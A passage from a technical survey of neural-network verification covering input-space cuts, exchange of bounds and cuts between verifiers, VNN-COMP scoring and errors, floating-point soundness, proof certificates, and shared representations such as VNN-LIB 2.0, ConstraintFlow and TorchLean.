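But if the property were y ≤ 2, which is also true, no number of such splits would prove it. The rectangle that contains the corner (1, 1) always includes inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, so neuron 2 stays open there and its triangle relaxation pushes the bound slightly above 2. Splitting along that line would settle the neuron's phase.

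*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) introduces DCut, a tool that makes such diagonal splits. These "cuts" divide the input region, unlike cutting planes, which tighten a relaxation. DCut chooses an open neuron and splits the region along the hyperplane where a linear bound on the neuron's pre-activation equals zero. Bound propagation normally takes a separate range for each input, so DCut changes coordinates to align the hyperplane with the axes and adds a linear layer in front of the network to convert the new coordinates back.

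The ranges in the new coordinates can include inputs outside the original region. If the running example uses z₁ and z₂ as coordinates, their ranges allow z₁ = z₂ = 2, which would require x₁ = 2. DCut therefore analyses the network again in the original coordinates, keeping the phase it has just fixed and any tighter neuron bounds.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a verifier that splits one input at a time, on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53 per cent of the instances. In one instance, it verified 64 subproblems while ReluVal verified 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.58 per cent of the instances, because every split requires solving linear programs. DCut may also fail to terminate. A tool that receives DCut's closed cases would have to accept either linear constraints on the inputs or the extra layer in front of the network.

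### Scores for choosing the next split

The number of branches depends heavily on which neuron the verifier splits first, so most tools score the candidates. DCut works backwards from the output, scoring each open neuron by its bounds and weights. BICCOS records how much each split improved the bound, but uses these scores to shorten cuts rather than to choose splits. Liao and colleagues' rule for picking which neurons to encode exactly, described in the previous section, serves a similar purpose.

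Scores are the safest thing to exchange because a bad score can lengthen the search but cannot produce a wrong verdict. The recipient therefore needs no proof and no record of the property. However, a score depends on the sender's relaxation. With triangles alone, both neurons of the running example look worth splitting, but neither split is necessary once the verifier has added a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1. A recipient with a tighter relaxation should therefore start from the scores it receives and update them from its own results.

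### What limits these exchanges

Time is the most obvious limit. BICCOS takes about 2 to 10 seconds to build its initial trees and, on hard instances, another 3 to 20 seconds to shorten cuts. Zhou and colleagues warn that if the time limit is too short, the search may end before the cuts have helped. It would make sense to try a quick proof first and exchange cuts only on the problems it leaves unsolved.

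Cuts and proofs also take up memory. GCP-CROWN used an average of 1,683 cuts per hard oval21 property, and a GPU processes many subproblems at once. Each subproblem fixes different phase variables, so adapting the cuts to every subproblem would take a lot of work. BICCOS instead lets all subproblems share one set of cuts and accounts for the fixed phases during bound propagation. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps from proofs to save memory and checking time.

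Cuts are also harder to translate than bounds because a single cut can refer to neurons in many layers, and the recipient must identify all of them correctly. An ONNX file can name the tensors z and a, but it doesn't contain the phase variable d. A verifier creates d only for neurons whose phase its own bounds don't determine, so a recipient with tighter bounds may have no such variable.

The recipient must then substitute the known phase. If neuron 1 is active, for example, d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1 becomes d₂ ≤ 0. Deleting the variable instead can make the verifier unsound. The cut −d₁ ≤ −1 would become 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so the verifier would close the branch without examining it. Zhou and colleagues found that the original GCP-CROWN formulas did not cover phase variables that branching had fixed, which could lead to incorrect results. They had to extend the formulas before they could use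 their own cuts.

Cuts can also depend on earlier ones. When BICCOS checks a shortened cut, it uses the cuts it already has, so a false cut could make later ones false too. To check a single cut, a recipient may need all the earlier cuts used in its proof.

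## Combining verdicts and checking them

A verdict refers only to a network's inputs and outputs, so verifiers can exchange verdicts without a shared naming scheme for the inner neurons. A platform still needs rules for merging partial answers and resolving contradictions.

### Two verifiers and a square cut in half

Suppose a platform cuts the input square of the running example at x₁ = 0. Verifier A solves a linear program with triangle relaxations, which gives y ≤ 4/3 on the left half and y ≤ 8/3 on the right. Verifier B works through the neurons' phases. It is exact but slower, so the platform uses it only on the right half.

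| Property | A, left half | A, right half | B, right half | Whole square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2.5 | holds | unknown | holds | holds |
| y ≤ 1.5 | holds | unknown | violated at (1, 0) | violated |
| y ≤ 1.2 | unknown | unknown | violated at (1, 0) | violated |

On the right half, B's answer replaces A's "unknown", which adds no information. The whole square gets "holds" only if every part does. A single counterexample shows that the property fails on the whole square, even if other parts are still undecided.

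The parts must cover the whole region. If somebody enters 0.9 instead of 1 as the right edge, the verifiers can correctly prove y ≤ 1.9 on both parts, but the property fails at (1, 0). The parts can safely overlap, as the two halves do here on the line x₁ = 0.

Before accepting a counterexample, the platform should confirm that it lies in the input region and run the network on it. If the run does not show a violation, the verdict becomes "unknown" rather than "holds", because another input may still violate the property. If the run does show a violation, it overrides any number of "holds" verdicts, so the platform should not decide by majority vote. Any verifier that returned "holds" has a bug, received a faulty translation, or assumed a different kind of arithmetic.

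Agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence. Girard-Satabin and colleagues argue that answers from different techniques can increase confidence in a system, but the increase depends on how much the tools have in common. For example, the baseline SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could make both return wrong answers. Verifiers that receive their input from the same platform also share any errors it makes in translation.

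### What the platforms combine

DNNV runs the network on each reported counterexample, but in 2022 it could not combine different verifiers' answers. Girard-Satabin and colleagues saw this as the main difference between DNNV and CAISAR, which could launch several verifiers on one task and summarise which had succeeded. CAISAR also accepted a single goal for a pipeline of models, such as a neural network whose outputs go to a support vector machine.

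CAISAR's developers planned closer cooperation, in which CAISAR could call one analyser repeatedly with tighter bounds until the answer was precise enough, or use transformations of the inputs to decide how to divide a region. They described automatic subgoals and refinement by several analyses as future research. In the long term, they aimed to build a knowledge base of past problems to help choose a strategy for new ones.

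Some of this now exists in a simple form, such as the goal splitting for Marabou and the merging of networks described earlier. It is unclear whether CAISAR can pass bounds between verifiers or learn from past runs. In the developers' 2025 experiments with ACAS Xu, each verifier ran independently.

### How the competition handles wrong answers

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) set out the scoring that the 2026 competition also used. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the true answer, so if tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample.

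Rounding complicates that test. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance. In the running example, y ≤ 2 is true on the square, but the input (1.0001, 0) is just outside the square and gives y = 2.0002. With a tolerance on the inputs, one verifier could prove the property and another refute it, and both could count as correct.

Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count against tools that returned "holds".

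Contradictory verdicts can therefore both earn points. This happened on a benchmark about adaptive cruise control, where α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each received credit for 17 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 50 instances, so at least one must have received both verdicts. The tolerance rule is the likely explanation.

The organisers count errors by tool rather than disagreements between tools. In the regular track, the results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample were:

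| Verifier | Results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on networks with hidden counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers |
| SuperSimple | 14 | networks that encode logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | networks that encode logical formulas |
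| α,β-CROWN | 1 | networks with hidden counterexamples |

These totals are a poor measure of how often the tools' proofs are wrong. A late bug in Agate, for example, made its counterexamples invalid. But the penalties did affect the ranking. NeuralSAT came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, 88.1 points behind PyRAT. Its 963 correct answers on the sentence classifiers would have earned 89.2 points without the 86 penalties, enough for third place.

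A false "holds" is harder to notice, because it is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed instances for which a strong search found a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. It is therefore impossible to tell from the scores whether ACT has a better method for these networks or some of its proofs are wrong.

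Two benchmarks address this problem directly. One encodes logical formulas with known answers, and the other contains planted counterexamples that are hard for standard searches to find. ACT's developers use another test, which runs sample inputs through the network and compares the results with the computed bounds. This test would expose the false bound z₁ ≤ 0.5 from the first section if the sample included (1, 0), where z₁ = 1, but passing it does not prove that a bound is correct.

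### Choosing a verifier

The competition results also roughly show how much algorithm selection could gain. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track. Choosing the best tool for each benchmark in hindsight would add only one instance, or 78 if all of ACT's transformer proofs are correct.

Selection helps more when no tool dominates. PyRAT solved 2,679 instances and NeuralSAT 2,637. PyRAT did better on networks for databases and video streaming, and NeuralSAT did better on several sets of image classifiers. Using the better of the two on each benchmark, and PyRAT on the planted counterexamples because NeuralSAT made errors there, would solve 2,779 instances. A perfect choice for each instance might solve more, but a real selector would sometimes choose the worse tool.

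A portfolio doesn't have to make that choice, but it inherits its members' errors. If it stops at the first answer, a single unsound member can make it return a false "holds". False counterexamples matter less because the platform can test them.

Many entrants already combine several methods, like small portfolios. NNV samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries increasingly precise analyses and finally an exact one where possible. PyRAT divides the input region on small problems and splits neurons' phases on larger ReLU networks. Wu and colleagues gave Marabou an integer-programming mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search can have complementary strengths. Some of this selection is manual, since NNV's developers adapt its approach to each benchmark. NNV also has a statistical mode that, like SOCRATES's sampling engine, gives only probabilistic guarantees.

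### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but deployed networks round their results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warns that a verifier gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks if it does not model rounding correctly or conservatively.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain the output that the deployed program computes, which can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. The researchers built networks that detect and exploit such features of their environment, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

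A small addition to the running example shows how such a network can work:

s = (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216, y′ = y + 10(1 − s).

In exact arithmetic s is 1, so y′ equals y and the property y′ ≤ 2.5 holds. But 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot represent 16,777,217. A program that adds from left to right rounds it to 16,777,216 and gets s = 0, which makes the output at least 10 for every input. In 64-bit arithmetic s is 1, so a verifier that used 64-bit numbers would prove the property even if it rounded pessimistically.

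Testing would expose this crude version immediately, but an attacker could restrict the effect to rare inputs. The verifier has no bug here, yet a "holds" verdict appears alongside a checked counterexample because the two verdicts apply to different arithmetic. A platform therefore has to store the arithmetic with each verdict. The "real" type in VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this possible for queries.

The 2020 paper recommends modelling floating-point details in both the verifier and the deployed program, or using quantised networks that avoid floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation than theoretical soundness. Software model checkers handled only small networks, which is consistent with this argument.

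### Proof certificates

Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network, but a "holds" verdict has no comparable evidence unless the verifier also produces a proof. With a proof, Cordeiro and colleagues explain, users only have to trust the proof checker, which is much simpler than the verifier. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying a mature neural-network verifier directly is close to infeasible.

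Such checks may become more important as verifiers become easier to write. Vibecheck's developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It received no penalties in the 2026 competition, but that record does not prove its code correct.

Marabou can record a proof as a tree that follows its case splits. Each leaf contains a list of multipliers based on the Farkas lemma. The lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with non-negative multipliers gives an obvious contradiction. A proof for the running example could have three leaves:

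| Case | Facts combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 inactive | a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≤ 2 | y ≤ 2 |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | a₁ ≤ 2 and a₂ ≤ 0 | y ≤ 2 |
| both active | y = 2x₁, and x₁ ≤ 1 multiplied by 2 | y ≤ 2 |

Each result contradicts y > 2.5. The bound a₂ ≤ 2 is a lemma with its own proof. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 gives z₂ ≤ 2, and applying the ReLU then gives a₂ ≤ 2. The checker repeats the additions and confirms that the cases cover both phases of each split neuron, without any search.

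In 2024, Wu and colleagues described Marabou's proof production, which then worked with only some of the verifier's features and not with parallel solving. Marabou's built-in proof checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that researchers have since developed the first certified proof checker for neural-network verification. Verifiers with probabilistic guarantees still lack such checkers, which would require formal libraries for probability theory.

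Proofs also need a common format. *PICID* notes that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, and that these use their own formats. Its extension of Marabou writes proofs in Alethe, a standard SMT proof format that an independent checker can read. The extension produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a solver-independent interface that stores the multipliers as exact fractions. Even a small rounding error can make a bound invalid. On the right half of the input square, the upper edge of each triangle gives the bound a ≤ (2/3)(z + 1). Rounding 2/3 to 0.666 lowers the limit at z = 2 to 1.998, which excludes the true value of 2.

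The proposed certificates can show that a case contains no counterexample or that a bound or cut follows from earlier constraints. A verifier could therefore check an imported cut before using it. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking one such certificate takes time proportional to the number of its non-zero coefficients and the length of its fractions. A complete proof can still take a long time to check if the search tree has many leaves.

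Removing unnecessary steps from a proof can reduce the time needed to check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports that its best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. Minimisation added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time, in addition to the overhead of producing the proof.

A certificate proves a verdict only for the problem the verifier received, so it does not reveal a wrong constant in the specification or a faulty translation from ONNX. A proof about real numbers also does not establish that the result holds in floating-point arithmetic. Roy and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB 1.0's lack of semantics hindered work on certificates, since a proof needs a precise statement to prove. The competition does not yet require proofs of "holds" verdicts, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them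 as a longer-term goal.

### Reusing a proof for a similar query

A proof for one input region can sometimes settle another, even if neither region contains the other, because different inputs can lead to similar values inside the network. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) use this fact in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*.

Suppose interval analysis has examined the running example for x₁ in [−0.2, 0.2] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Both post-activations lie in [0, 1.2], so y ≤ 2.4 and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. A second query has x₁ in [0.3, 0.5] and x₂ in [−0.6, 0.6]. This input region does not overlap the first, but both post-activations lie in [0, 1.1], which is inside the earlier range, so the verifier can stop there and return "holds".

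Fischer and colleagues call the stored set of inner values a template. The verifier must first prove that every point in the template leads to an output that satisfies the property. That proof concerns only the later layers, so unlike most neuron bounds, it does not depend on the input region, though it does depend on the network's weights and the output condition.

They measured how often such matches occur in a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. One set of queries allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1, and the other allowed arbitrary changes inside a 2 × 2 pixel patch. The inner values for the patch query fitted inside those for the whole-image query in 61 per cent of cases after the first layer and 83 per cent after the fifth. Later matches are more common but save less work, because the verifier has already analysed most of the network by then.

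Larger templates match more often but are harder to prove. Finding the best set of templates is computationally infeasible, so Fischer and colleagues approximate it with templates built from earlier proofs. In their experiments, up to 95 per cent of queries matched a template. A poor template cannot make the method unsound as long as its proof is correct. If a query matches no template, the verifier continues with its ordinary analysis.

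## What a shared representation has to hold

A verifier can use another tool's finding only if it knows which network and neurons the finding concerns and under what conditions it is true. The wrong verdicts in the earlier examples came from losing part of this information, so a shared representation has to identify the network and record each finding's neurons and conditions.

### Names and a map back

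A fact about an inner neuron holds for a particular set of weights and a particular definition of the operators. The representation therefore has to identify the exact network file, for example by a checksum, and the version of ONNX that defines its operators. Roy and colleagues emphasise that every verification task should record both the ONNX version and the VNN-LIB version, which is not always done at present.

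Every inner tensor needs its own name, so that z and a stay separate. Naming the operations would not be enough, because one ONNX operation can produce several tensors. A hidden declaration in VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore refers to an operation's output.

Names also have to survive simplification. When a translator merges layers, some tensors disappear, and the representation needs a map that expresses each missing tensor through the remaining ones. In the batch-normalised version of the running example, folding removes u₁, so the map would store u₁ = 2z₁ + 3. Suppose a verifier that reads the original file derives

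a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.25u₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.25.

Substituting 2z₁ + 3 for u₁ gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1, the cut from the earlier sections. A verifier that has only the simplified network can use the cut in this form.

Such an expression exists whenever a translator merges affine operations, because the missing value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus a constant. If a translator fuses a matrix multiplication with the ReLU that follows, z₁ can't be recovered from a₁, since a₁ is zero for every negative z₁. But z₁ still equals x₁ + x₂, so the map can express it in terms of the layer's inputs. Neurons that a translator adds, such as those DNNV appends to encode a property, need to be marked to distinguish them from those in the user's network.

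### What to store with each fact

Each field in the table would have prevented an error from an earlier section.

| Field | Error without it |
|---|---|
| Statement about named tensors | a verifier reads a bound on a₁ as a bound on z₁ and discards half of the input square |
| Input region | a verifier applies y ≤ 1, true on the left half, to the whole square |
| Branch assumptions | a₁ ≤ 0 stays in force after the search has left that branch |
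| Dependence on the property | d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1 leads to a false proof of y ≤ 1.5 |
| Arithmetic | a proof about real numbers covers a program whose 32-bit output is at least 10 |
| Producer and its settings | after somebody finds a bug in a verifier, nobody knows which facts to withdraw |
| Certificate and the earlier facts it uses | the false bound z₁ ≤ 0.5 looks the same as a proved one |

Some facts need more detail. A result from random sampling needs its probability, error rates and sampling distribution. If a model-checking query contains several copies of the network, the representation has to record which copy each fact is about.

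### When a fact expires

With these fields, a verifier can decide whether a fact applies to a new query. Let S be the set of inputs that lie in the fact's region, satisfy its branch assumptions and, if the fact depends on the property, violate that property. The fact is true for every input in S. Let S′ be the set of inputs that could be counterexamples in the new query's current branch. The fact is safe to use if

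S′ ⊆ S.

Shrinking the region, adding a case split or weakening the property can only make S′ smaller, so the fact remains valid. The fact is no longer guaranteed to hold if enlarging the region, leaving a branch or strengthening the property adds inputs outside S.

Comparing two boxes or two output limits takes almost no time, but in general, checking whether S contains S′ can be as hard as verification itself. For example, if a fact assumes that neuron 1 is active, the recipient may have to prove that neuron 1 is active throughout its own region. A sensible rule is to drop the fact whenever a quick comparison fails. This may lengthen the search but cannot produce a wrong verdict.

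Other events invalidate facts for every query. After a network is retrained, its old bounds and cuts can't be used unless they are proved again. If a counterexample refutes a fact, the proofs that relied on it no longer hold. Frama-C's consolidated statuses already track such dependencies for C programs.

### A record for two cuts

The running example's two cuts show how such records would work. The format below is an illustration and not part of any existing standard.

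| Field | First cut | Second cut |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 1 | z₁ ≤ 0 or z₂ ≤ 0 |
| Input region | x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] | x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] |
| Branch assumptions | none | none |
| Dependence on the property | none | holds only where y > 2.5 |
| Arithmetic | real | real |
| Producer | multi-neuron relaxation | branch and bound |
| Certificate | four cases, one input limit in each | one case: y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 |

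The second statement replaces d₁ + d₂ ≤ 1, because an ONNX file contains no phase variables. The certificate for this statement shows that no counterexample has both neurons active.

The first certificate uses the identity 2a − z = |z| for a ReLU, which turns the cut into |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. The left side is 2x₁ if both neurons are active, 2x₂ if only neuron 1 is active, −2x₂ if only neuron 2 is active, and −2x₁ if neither is active. In each case, one of the input limits keeps the left side at or below 2.

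A second verifier that receives these records can compare them with its own query:

| New query | First cut | Second cut |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2.7 on the same square | use | use |
| y ≤ 2.2 on the same square | use; it proves the property | drop |
| y ≤ 1.5 with x₂ in [−0.5, 0.5] | use; it gives only y ≤ 2 | drop; it would cause a false proof |
| y ≤ 2.5 on [−2, 2]² | drop | drop |

The second cut is harmless for y ≤ 2.2, because y never exceeds 2 on the square. But the record covers only inputs with y > 2.5, which isn't enough to show this, so the verifier drops a cut it could have kept.

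The arithmetic field matters even for the first cut, which holds for every input in the square under exact arithmetic. At the input (1, 0.00000008), 32-bit arithmetic rounds z₁ up to about 1.00000012 and z₂ to about 0.99999994. The left side of the cut is then about 2.00000006 and the right side about 2.00000003, so the cut fails. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic would have to add a small margin to the cut before using it.

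VNN-LIB 2.0 can express both statements. With Z and A declared as the hidden tensors "z" and "a", they become:

```
(assert (<= (+ A[0,0] A[0,1])
            (+ (* 0.5 Z[0,0]) (* 0.5 Z[0,1]) 1.0)))
(assert (or (<= Z[0,0] 0.0) (<= Z[0,1] 0.0)))
```

Adding either line to the query for y ≤ 2.5 leaves its satisfiability unchanged, because every counterexample to that property would satisfy both lines. But the grammar has only one kind of assertion, so it has no way to mark these lines as derived or to record their scope or source. If somebody copies the second line into the query for y ≤ 1.5, a solver will correctly report that the new file is unsatisfiable, even though the property is false.

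Keeping the records in a separate file next to the query would avoid this problem without changing the language. Roy and colleagues have received a proposal for a standard certificate format that could supply one of the fields.

### How the existing candidates compare

Four existing representations could serve as a starting point. ONNX with VNN-LIB 2.0 consists of files that any tool can read, while the other three are data structures inside programs. One of these is in auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library that α,β-CROWN uses. auto_LiRPA turns a PyTorch model into a graph whose nodes compute bounds.

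| Candidate | Names of inner tensors | Derived facts | Scope, producer and certificate | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX with VNN-LIB 2.0 | from the ONNX file | only as ordinary assertions | no place for them | a type for each declared tensor |
| NIR | an identifier and the original name | no field | no field | a computation type for each node |
| DNNV's graph | simplification can remove tensors | no field described | no field described | not specified |
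| auto_LiRPA's graph | nodes inside one program | current bounds, in memory | implicit in the current run | PyTorch's number types |

ONNX with VNN-LIB 2.0 comes closest to what a shared representation needs for naming and arithmetic, and auto_LiRPA comes closest for storing facts. NIR and DNNV's graph are easier to edit. Alberti and colleagues can convert NIR back into ONNX after editing it, and DNNV can export its graph to ONNX, PyTorch and TensorFlow. But neither Alberti and colleagues nor Shriver and colleagues describe a map that recovers the inner values their edits remove. Their translations don't need one because they only have to preserve the final answer. Tools need such a map only when they exchange facts about inner neurons.

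### ConstraintFlow: a language for the analyses themselves

A record can name the analysis that produced a bound, but the recipient may not know whether that analysis is sound. Researchers usually prove by hand that the published algorithm is sound, and programmers then modify it to run faster. Checking the finished code is difficult because libraries such as auto_LiRPA are large programs in general-purpose languages.

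ConstraintFlow describes how an abstract-interpretation analysis derives its bounds, whereas ONNX and VNN-LIB describe what to verify. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) specifies DeepPoly in 13 lines, compared with thousands of lines of C in an existing implementation.

A ConstraintFlow specification begins with a shape, which lists what the analysis stores for each neuron. DeepPoly's shape for a neuron n consists of two numbers, l and u, and two linear expressions over other neurons, L and U. They must satisfy

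l ≤ n ≤ u and L ≤ n ≤ U.

The specification then gives each operation a transformer, which computes the output neuron's shape from the shapes of its inputs. If a ReLU's input z has a lower bound l below 0 and an upper bound u above 0, DeepPoly's transformer returns the numbers 0 and u and the expressions 0 and u(z − l)/(u − l). In the running example, these are 0, 2, 0 and 0.5z + 1. A final line sets the order in which the analysis visits the neurons, which can run forwards or backwards through the network.

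A built-in operation called traverse handles DeepPoly's backward substitution. The user chooses the direction, the order of replacement, what replaces each neuron, and when to stop. For y = a₁ + a₂ in the running example, the first replacement gives y ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 2. Stopping there and inserting z₁ ≤ 2 and z₂ ≤ 2 gives y ≤ 4, which is no better than the interval bound. Continuing to the inputs gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. Stopping earlier saves time but loses precision, and the user can change the stopping point without rewriting the rest of the analysis.

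### Proving an analysis sound for many networks

The first version of ConstraintFlow had no formal semantics. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) added a grammar, a type system, a semantics and a verification procedure called ProveSound. For each transformer, ProveSound uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the shape of the output neuron could be wrong when the shapes of the input neurons are correct.

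In the ReLU case, Z3 searches for values with l ≤ z ≤ u and a = max(0, z) that violate one of the output bounds. There are none, so the transformer is sound. If a programmer forgot to subtract l and wrote a ≤ uz/(u − l), Z3 could return l = −2, u = 2 and z = 1, for which the faulty upper bound is 0.5 but a is 1.

The proof has to cover networks that don't exist yet, so ProveSound starts with the operation's input and output neurons and adds others only when the transformer refers to them. Backward substitution takes an unknown number of steps, so the user supplies a condition that should hold throughout, such as "the expression is never smaller than the neuron's value". ProveSound checks that this condition holds at the start and that each step preserves it.

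The resulting proof covers networks with any number of layers, but only up to a set number of neurons per layer. For affine layers, the main tests set this limit at 2,048. Proving DeepPoly's ReLU transformer sound took about 1.5 seconds, and proving its affine transformer sound took nearly 15 minutes. Each proof has to be done only once for a given analysis and limit, however many networks the analysis is later used on. The researchers also inserted random bugs into the transformers, and ProveSound took between under a tenth of a second and half an hour to find them.

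ConstraintFlow can also describe a combination of techniques. PolyZ, a new analysis in the 2025 paper, stores DeepPoly's expressions and a zonotope for each neuron. After an affine layer, it keeps the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. For the running example's output, the zonotope gives [−1, 3] and DeepPoly gives [0, 3], so PolyZ keeps [0, 3]. ProveSound can automatically verify that PolyZ's transformers, including this exchange of bounds, are sound.

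One proof can cover a family of analyses. The lower edge of an open ReLU's relaxation can have any slope from 0 to 1, and α-CROWN chooses the slope by gradient descent. The SymPoly analysis leaves the slope as an unknown in that range, so a proof that SymPoly is sound applies to every slope in the range.

ConstraintFlow describes analyses but does not store their results for a particular network, so it is not a complete base for exchanging facts. Its transformers compute the shape of one neuron at a time. Singh, Sarita and colleagues leave specifications for several neurons to future work, so ProveSound does not yet cover a rule that derives the cut linking a₁ and a₂. Verifying transformers for sigmoid and tanh may be undecidable. ProveSound's proofs concern formulas over real numbers, so they do not rule out rounding errors or bugs in a separate implementation. Within these limits, a ConstraintFlow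 specification would be a good entry for a record's producer field, because the recipient could check the rule behind a bound.

### Network graphs in proof assistants

The Agda version of VNN-LIB 2.0 defines what a query means but leaves the meaning of each network operator to the model format. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) defines both the graph and its operators in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant that can check mathematical proofs. Each node in a TorchLean graph has an operator and a shape. Before a network runs, Lean rejects it if its layers have incompatible shapes.

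The same graph can be evaluated with different kinds of values. The running example maps (1, 0) to 2 with real numbers and maps the input square to [0, 4] with intervals. Because both calculations use the same operator definitions, George and colleagues can prove that the interval result always contains the real-number result. TorchLean also includes a model of 32-bit arithmetic that specifies every bit.

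External verifiers can send TorchLean a certificate for a property, containing intervals for the pre-activations, linear bounds for each node, the slopes of the ReLU relaxations and, optionally, the phases that a branch assumes. Lean repeats the calculations on its own graph and accepts the certificate only if the bounds agree. The certificate covers many of the facts that verifiers exchange and ties them to a graph with a defined meaning, but its listed contents do not include general cuts that link several neurons.

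The experiments are small. On 30 digit-classification problems, TorchLean's interval analysis proved none of the properties and its linear bounds proved six. An outside α-CROWN program found bounds for 13, but these count as checked only once Lean has replayed them. The replay also uses Lean's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which its proof checker cannot verify, and an unverified Python script first converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files. The six results depend on both the arithmetic and the script being correct.

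The precise model of 32-bit arithmetic would remove the first of these assumptions, but it is slow. In a test that refined a neural controller, one stage took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in Python.

Other proof assistants have related tools. George and colleagues cite a 2023 project that imports networks into Isabelle/HOL to prove their properties, and a 2025 network converter for Coq with a formal proof of correctness. A verified converter would help a shared representation, since an error in translation affects every verifier that uses the result.

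### The case for keeping tools integrated

The leading verifiers exchange facts internally without a shared representation. α,β-CROWN keeps bounds in GPU memory and updates many subproblems at once, and Marabou passes new bounds to its search immediately. Writing these bounds to files would take time and disk space. The steering network DAVE-2 has 82,669 neurons, so storing a lower and an upper bound for each as 32-bit numbers takes about 0.66 megabytes. A search that wrote these bounds for each of 100,000 branches would produce about 66 gigabytes.

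Verifiers from different laboratories don't have to exchange facts often. Reluplex ran much faster after it was given a single set of bounds from Li and colleagues, and BICCOS's cuts helped an integer-programming solver. The additional fields for region, assumptions and producer need not take much space either, since all the bounds from one run can share a single entry for them.

These gains are measured, but in both cases researchers connected two particular programs. There seems to be no comparable test of independently developed verifiers exchanging bounds or cuts through a common format. The time needed to write and read files is also uncertain. Alberti and colleagues timed complete runs of CAISAR, so their results do not show how much of that time was spent writing and reading files.

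Their experiments do show that a common form can slow verification for other reasons. PyRAT became much slower on the edited ACAS Xu networks and took far longer than SAVer on support vector machines. But nnenum barely slowed down on the edited networks it could read, so part of the slowdown depends on how well a verifier handles the translated graph. A translator that kept large tensors together might avoid some of the slowdown.

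Another objection is that a common format may be limited to what the least capable tool that uses it supports. This has already happened to some extent with problem descriptions. ONNX had 193 operators when Alberti and colleagues wrote their paper, but NIR supports only some of them. CAISAR avoids moving conditionals into a network because few verifiers accept them.

A recipient can ignore facts, unlike the network's operations. A verifier that skips an operation solves the wrong problem, whereas one that skips a cut only has a looser relaxation. The format can therefore include cuts that most tools cannot read. A translator could also weaken a cut for a verifier that stores only intervals, for example by sending just the bound y ≤ 2.

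Restricting the format to simple facts would exclude nearly all the CPLEX cuts that Zhang and colleagues examined, because those cuts involved several layers. Their count does not measure how much longer the searches would take without them.

Developers of the strongest tools may see little reason to support a shared format, because their programs already solve most benchmark problems on their own. Problems that no verifier solves alone would therefore be a good test of whether exchanging facts helps. One candidate is CAISAR's comparison of two networks' outputs, on which all the tools timed out when run separately.
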